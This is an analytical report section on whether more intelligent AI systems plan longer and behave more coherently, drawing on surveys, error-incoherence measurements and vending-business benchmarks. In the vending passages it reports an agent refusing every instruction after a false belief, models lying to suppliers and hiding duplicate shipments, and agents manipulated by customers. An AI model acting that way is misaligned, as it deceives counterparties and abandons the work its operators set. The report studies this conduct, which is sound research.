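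Classical planners such as LAMA and Fast Downward are a somewhat unclear case. They work across domains, accepting any problem written in the right formal language, and disguising the names in a problem doesn't affect them. But a person has to write the problem in that language, and the planners can't do anything except plan. They also learn nothing from experience, so they fail Butlin's condition that planning be learned. Dung could exclude them for that reason, but he can't exclude AlphaGo, since he credits it with some planning ability himself, and AlphaZero did learn which positions are valuable, although its designers supplied the rules.

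Unlike these programs, GPT-4 could discuss almost any subject in 2023, but it planned poorly, solving only about 12% of the planning problems that Valmeekam and colleagues gave it, averaged across domains. A sample of only GPT-4 and Fast Downward would have shown a perfect negative correlation between general intelligence and planning. General models have since caught up at planning, as Dung would expect, but the narrow programs have not become more general.

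A small share of exceptions can greatly weaken a strong correlation. Suppose that intelligence and planning horizon correlate at 0.8 among general-purpose systems, and that we add narrow planners whose intelligence is two standard deviations below the average for those systems and whose horizon is two above. If the narrow planners make up 5% of the combined sample, the correlation falls to 0.5. At 10% it is 0.29, and at 20% it is zero. Chess engines, route planners and scheduling programs are common, so a strong correlation is unlikely to hold across all AI systems that plan.

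Dung's best reply is to limit the claim to open-ended environments. In chess, someone has already specified the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning. A person who wants to open a restaurant has to find out which actions are possible and which facts matter. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly distinguish discovering actions and their effects, which takes broad knowledge, from putting known actions in a workable order, which takes depth. Narrow planners do only the ordering. AlphaZero can plan many moves ahead in chess, but it can't plan for a restaurant owner because nobody can give it the rules of the restaurant business.

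This reply is reasonable, and it matches Dung's interest in agents that act in the world. But it narrows the claim and could make it trivial. If "open-ended" means an environment where only a generally intelligent agent can plan well, the correlation is true by definition. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the environment first, such as a simulated business that runs for several years, and then measure how far ahead each system plans in it. A narrow system that learned to run the business well for years would then count against the claim.

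The more often developers combine language models with checking programs or classical planners, the less we can infer from a system's general intelligence about how far ahead it can plan. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that a language model should suggest plans and a reliable program should check them. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on 50 block problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. Using a checking program's feedback on the errors in each plan, GPT-4 found a correct plan for 41 of the problems within 15 rounds. The feedback greatly improved its success on such problems without changing its knowledge of history or medicine. Developers can also have a model translate a problem into formal language and pass it to a classical planner.

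## Whether more intelligent agents behave more coherently

Dung's prediction is about coherent plans, but most of the evidence so far concerns how long plans are. Coherence, or sticking to the same goals without undoing one's own work, need not increase with length. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it tends to behave. His first example is humans, who seem to be the cleverest animals but often sabotage their own aims. If he is right, the agents best able to work out long plans would be the least likely to stick to them.

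### A ranking of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking other researchers for their judgements. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the design again. One person listed well-known AI models, a second listed non-human organisms, a third listed famous people of varying intelligence, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. All of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

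People judging intelligence were told to consider an entity's capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity uses it. The coherence question had three versions, meant to express the same idea: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), how well its behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

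On average, one group ranked entities as less coherent when the other group ranked them as more intelligent. This held separately for living creatures (including people), AI models and organisations, though the trend looks weaker for organisations. People also judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar judged intelligence. They largely agreed about which entities were intelligent but disagreed widely about which were coherent, so they may have interpreted coherence differently.

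Intelligent creatures might look incoherent because their behaviour is complicated. It is easy to summarise what an oak tree does in a way that sounds like a goal, but much harder to summarise what a person does, even if every part of it serves some purpose. The raters may therefore have ranked entities by how complicated their behaviour looks rather than by how coherent it is. Simple behaviour can also look purposeful only because we see it in the surroundings it suits. Ants that follow a scent trail home seem to know what they are doing, but if the trail forms a loop, they may walk in circles.

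The three versions of the question also have different answers in practice. Someone who cares about her children, her research and her choir has no single fixed goal, but she can pursue all three without undermining any of them. Someone else whose only ambition is to write a novel may abandon a new draft every spring. He counts as more coherent than she does on the first version of the question, but less coherent on the third. More intelligent creatures probably have more goals, and more varied ones, which would lower their rank on the first version regardless of their rank on the third.

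The choice of entities could also produce a negative correlation. People asked for well-known organisations will name successful ones, and an organisation can succeed by being clever or by being well coordinated. If intelligence and coherence were independent and normally distributed across all organisations, but we had heard only of the 10% with the highest sum of the two, the correlation among those would be about −0.7, because a famous organisation that is weak on one must be strong on the other. This matters less for the animals, which nobody picks for being successful.

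Sohl-Dickstein's instruction to his raters to ignore effectiveness matters most for Dung's prediction. This report defines general intelligence as the ability to reach goals, so an agent that keeps undoing its own work is less intelligent for that reason. Ignoring effectiveness makes the test less circular, but it also means that Sohl-Dickstein's result and Dung's prediction could both be true. An agent's effectiveness might be roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share of that ability that serves its goals. In that case, an agent whose ability doubles while the share falls from 80% to 60% is still one and a half times as effective as before.

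The survey is a small pilot study of opinion, and I would give it little weight, though it did lead to an attempt at measurement.

### Measuring inconsistent errors in AI models

Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and looked at how the results differed. They divided the error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance. For a set of tasks *i*,

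$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)} .$$

At 0, the model fails in the same way every time. At 1, its failures have no consistent direction.

In the version for programming tasks, each attempt scores 1 if the model's code passes a test and 0 if it fails. If the model passes in a share *p* of its attempts, its average score is 1 − *p* below a perfect score, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate.

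| Share of attempts that pass | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

For a single test, then, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that always fails scores as perfectly coherent, and one that fails once in a hundred attempts scores as almost completely incoherent. With many tests, the score is an average of the pass rates, weighted toward the tests the model fails most often.

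The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and repaired real software in SWE-bench. They also answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would mind being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one such question in almost every attempt. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a different formula, based on the probabilities of the answers, that divides error similarly.

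Hägele and colleagues' clearest result came from sorting tasks by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. The greater difficulty of longer tasks doesn't guarantee this result, because a model can make more mistakes without becoming less consistent in them. If a model passes nine tests every time and fails the tenth every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each of ten harder tests half the time, it makes five times as many errors and its error-incoherence is 0.5. But if it passes five of the harder tests every time and fails the other five every time, it makes just as many errors and its error-incoherence is still 0.

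The researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. Attempts that took more reasoning or more actions than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. This doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, since an attempt may be long because the model got into trouble early and tried one thing after another. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. That would be odd if length caused the inconsistency.

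Averaging several answers to a question helped more. It divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias and variance contribute equally to the error, averaging four answers reduces error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Larger models and the case against the measure

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models differed on the hardest questions. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but on hard questions variance fell more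 slowly than bias.

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks had from 47,000 to 5 million parameters and took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the target, and as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that networks learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to keep moving towards it reliably. However, part of the trend comes from the smallest networks, which lost the correct path after a while and then stagnated. Stagnation keeps variance low, though few people would call it coherent.

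Critics objected that a model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent, as in the last row of the table. A superhuman agent that almost never fails could get a worse score than a broken program that prints the same wrong answer to every question. The critics also thought that the paper's summary overemphasized cases where larger models were less coherent.

In a post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues explain that they care about "what do errors look like, rather than how frequently they occur". They want to know whether a future AI system that does something harmful will be steadily pursuing a wrong goal or having something more like an industrial accident. For that purpose, it makes sense for the measure to cover only failures. In the post, they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the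 ICLR 2026 conference listing uses the term "incoherence", while the current paper uses "error-incoherence".

A more basic problem for long-range planning is that the measure compares separate attempts with one another, whereas a plan has to be coherent within a single attempt. Suppose we ask a model thirty times to arrange a trip to Rome, and count only travel by train as correct. If it books a train and a hotel for matching dates in half the attempts, and a flight and a hotel for matching dates in the other half, every trip is coherent but the error-incoherence is 0.5. If it books the flight for May and the hotel for June in all thirty attempts, no trip is coherent but the error-incoherence is 0.

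Differences between attempts may still result from problems within them. A model that is easily diverted from its task will be diverted at different points each time, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found when models added up long lists of numbers. Checking this would require examining the individual attempts.

### A year with a vending machine

One way to test an agent's coherence is to leave it in charge of something for a long time and see whether it keeps to its purpose. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine business. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are all easy, so if an agent fails after months, the cause is more likely to be the length of the job than the difficulty of any one step.

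Every model failed in some of the early runs, often after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and the agents rarely recovered. The Decoder describes a Claude agent that wrongly concluded it had to close the business, tried to reach a non-existent FBI office, and eventually refused every instruction, writing that the matter was now one for law enforcement. Claude 3.5 Haiku mistakenly decided that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly wild legal threats.

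These are failures of the kind of coherence that plans need. The agent could already order crisps and had done so many times, but after forming one false belief, it stopped doing anything that served its original goal.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, from the company that made the first version, is harder. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results from September 2026:

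| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the deterioration that ruined earlier runs. As models became more capable, they also became better at staying on one job for a long time. That favours Dung over the hot mess theory, at least for this kind of coherence. However, the improvement is partly due to changes in the benchmark, whose second version gives agents better tools for taking notes and setting reminders, and clearer criteria for success.

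Among the leading models, the balances follow general capability much less closely. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were two points apart on Epoch AI's index, but Astra made nearly three times as much money. Opus 5.5, which shared first place with Astra on that index in October, made less than the older Opus 5.

These gaps are not good evidence of differences in coherence, because the top models also all get good prices from suppliers, by haggling or by looking elsewhere. An agent can pursue profit single-mindedly for a year and still negotiate poorly. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that, generally, little can be learned from final outcomes about why an agent succeeded or failed.

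An agent's honesty also affects its balance. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had previously paid prices about a fifth lower than it really had. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counts both as misconduct, and both may well have saved money. Astra never lied and still came first, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score. Coherence also isn't good in itself, since a written policy like Grok's can keep an agent misbehaving consistently.

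### Real shops

These agents have had more trouble with real customers than with simulated ones. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs reports that Claude handled stock, prices and orders for several weeks but lost money at first, partly because of an ill-judged discount scheme.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of its agents in real shops had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. In one case, a customer who wanted nothing in stock asked to buy credit for later. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold it at the happy-hour price, in effect borrowing on terrible terms. A customer had also asked it to include scores for trust and business in every message, and it seemed to prioritize raising those scores over making a profit.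 The agent stayed polite and busy, but its behavior was incoherent because a customer's request seemed to have replaced its goal.

A newspaper later gave two agents a kiosk and $1,000, with one agent acting as the other's chief executive. According to Futurism, they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters had manipulated the shopkeeping agent into giving away its stock. Agents in simulations don't face people who try to talk them out of their goals for fun.

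Newer models still lose money when they run businesses, but the latest experiment is much too short to test coherence. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost $89 on average and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's lost about $203 each and made 11 sales between them, and Gemini 4 Neon's lost about $256 each and made one. Astra came first because it spent so little, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. A human founder might also have lost money after three days.

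### Why long tasks might require coherence

The most direct argument against the hot mess theory is that an agent can't succeed at long tasks without being coherent. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) noted that AI systems of the time were bad at long tasks, such as big new engineering projects, and also didn't seem to want anything very much. He thinks these are more or less the same fact.

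Soares defines wanting by behavior an observer can see, whatever happens inside the system: an agent wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards it no matter what gets in its way. The world is too large and surprising to plan for completely, so a long project will meet unforeseen obstacles. An agent that switched goals at each obstacle would rarely finish what it started. Even an agent with a 5% chance of switching permanently at each obstacle would have only about a 0.6% chance of still pursuing its original goal after a hundred obstacles.

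Soares adds that the goal an agent pursues may not be the one its developers intended. So if his argument is right, capable systems are more likely to be coherent, but not necessarily safer.

The argument is more convincing about what success on long tasks requires than about which part of a system must keep it directed at the goal. Suppose a shop owner asks a language model every morning what would most increase profits, and then does it. The shop will steadily pursue profit for years, but if she asks one day how to give away as much bread as possible, the model will help with that just as readily. In Soares's sense, the shop as a whole wants profit and the model doesn't. A scaffold can take the owner's place by repeating the goal to the model at every turn.

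Another example is writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, which Soares mentions as something AI was bad at. An author can plant clues without holding much in mind by deciding on the ending first, writing it down and consulting the note in every chapter. The series would still be coherent, but mostly because of the note.

Soares says that his point seems "almost tautological". If so, it can't by itself support an empirical correlation between intelligence and coherence. It links coherence to success on long tasks, but whether generally intelligent agents succeed at long tasks is part of what Dung is predicting. A model could be very good at solving thousands of short problems and still be unable to combine the solutions into a project.

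Commercial pressure partly links general ability to coherence on long tasks in AI systems, because developers train the same models for both and drop those that lack either. Evolution may have linked the two in animals as well, since an intelligent animal that kept abandoning its nest would leave few descendants.

### The coherence that a long plan needs

To carry out a long plan, an agent has to keep the same goal throughout one stretch of activity, avoid undoing its own work, and return to the goal after a setback. The goal doesn't have to be simple or the only one the agent has, and the agent doesn't have to pursue it the same way every time.

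Only the third version of Sohl-Dickstein's question, about self-undermining behaviour, concerns coherent planning, and his raters combined it with the other two in a single ranking. Error-incoherence concerns only how consistent an agent's errors are from one attempt to another. The network that imitates an optimiser is closer to a test of planning, because it must keep moving towards one point for 2,048 steps, but it meets no new obstacles and has no other task. Neither study therefore gives much reason to think that more intelligent agents plan less coherently.

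The vending machine runs test the right kind of coherence, and they suggest that it has improved with general capability. But a bank balance is a crude measure of coherence, and the records of those runs would allow a better one. Researchers could count how often an agent reverses a decision without having learned anything new, for example by cutting a price on Monday and restoring it on Tuesday, or by cancelling an order it still needs. They could also send the agent a false alarm, such as an email announcing that the business has closed, and time how long it takes to check the claim and resume selling. If models with higher general scores reversed fewer decisions and recovered sooner, without a scaffold that repeats the goal, that would be direct evidence for the coherence half of Dung's prediction.
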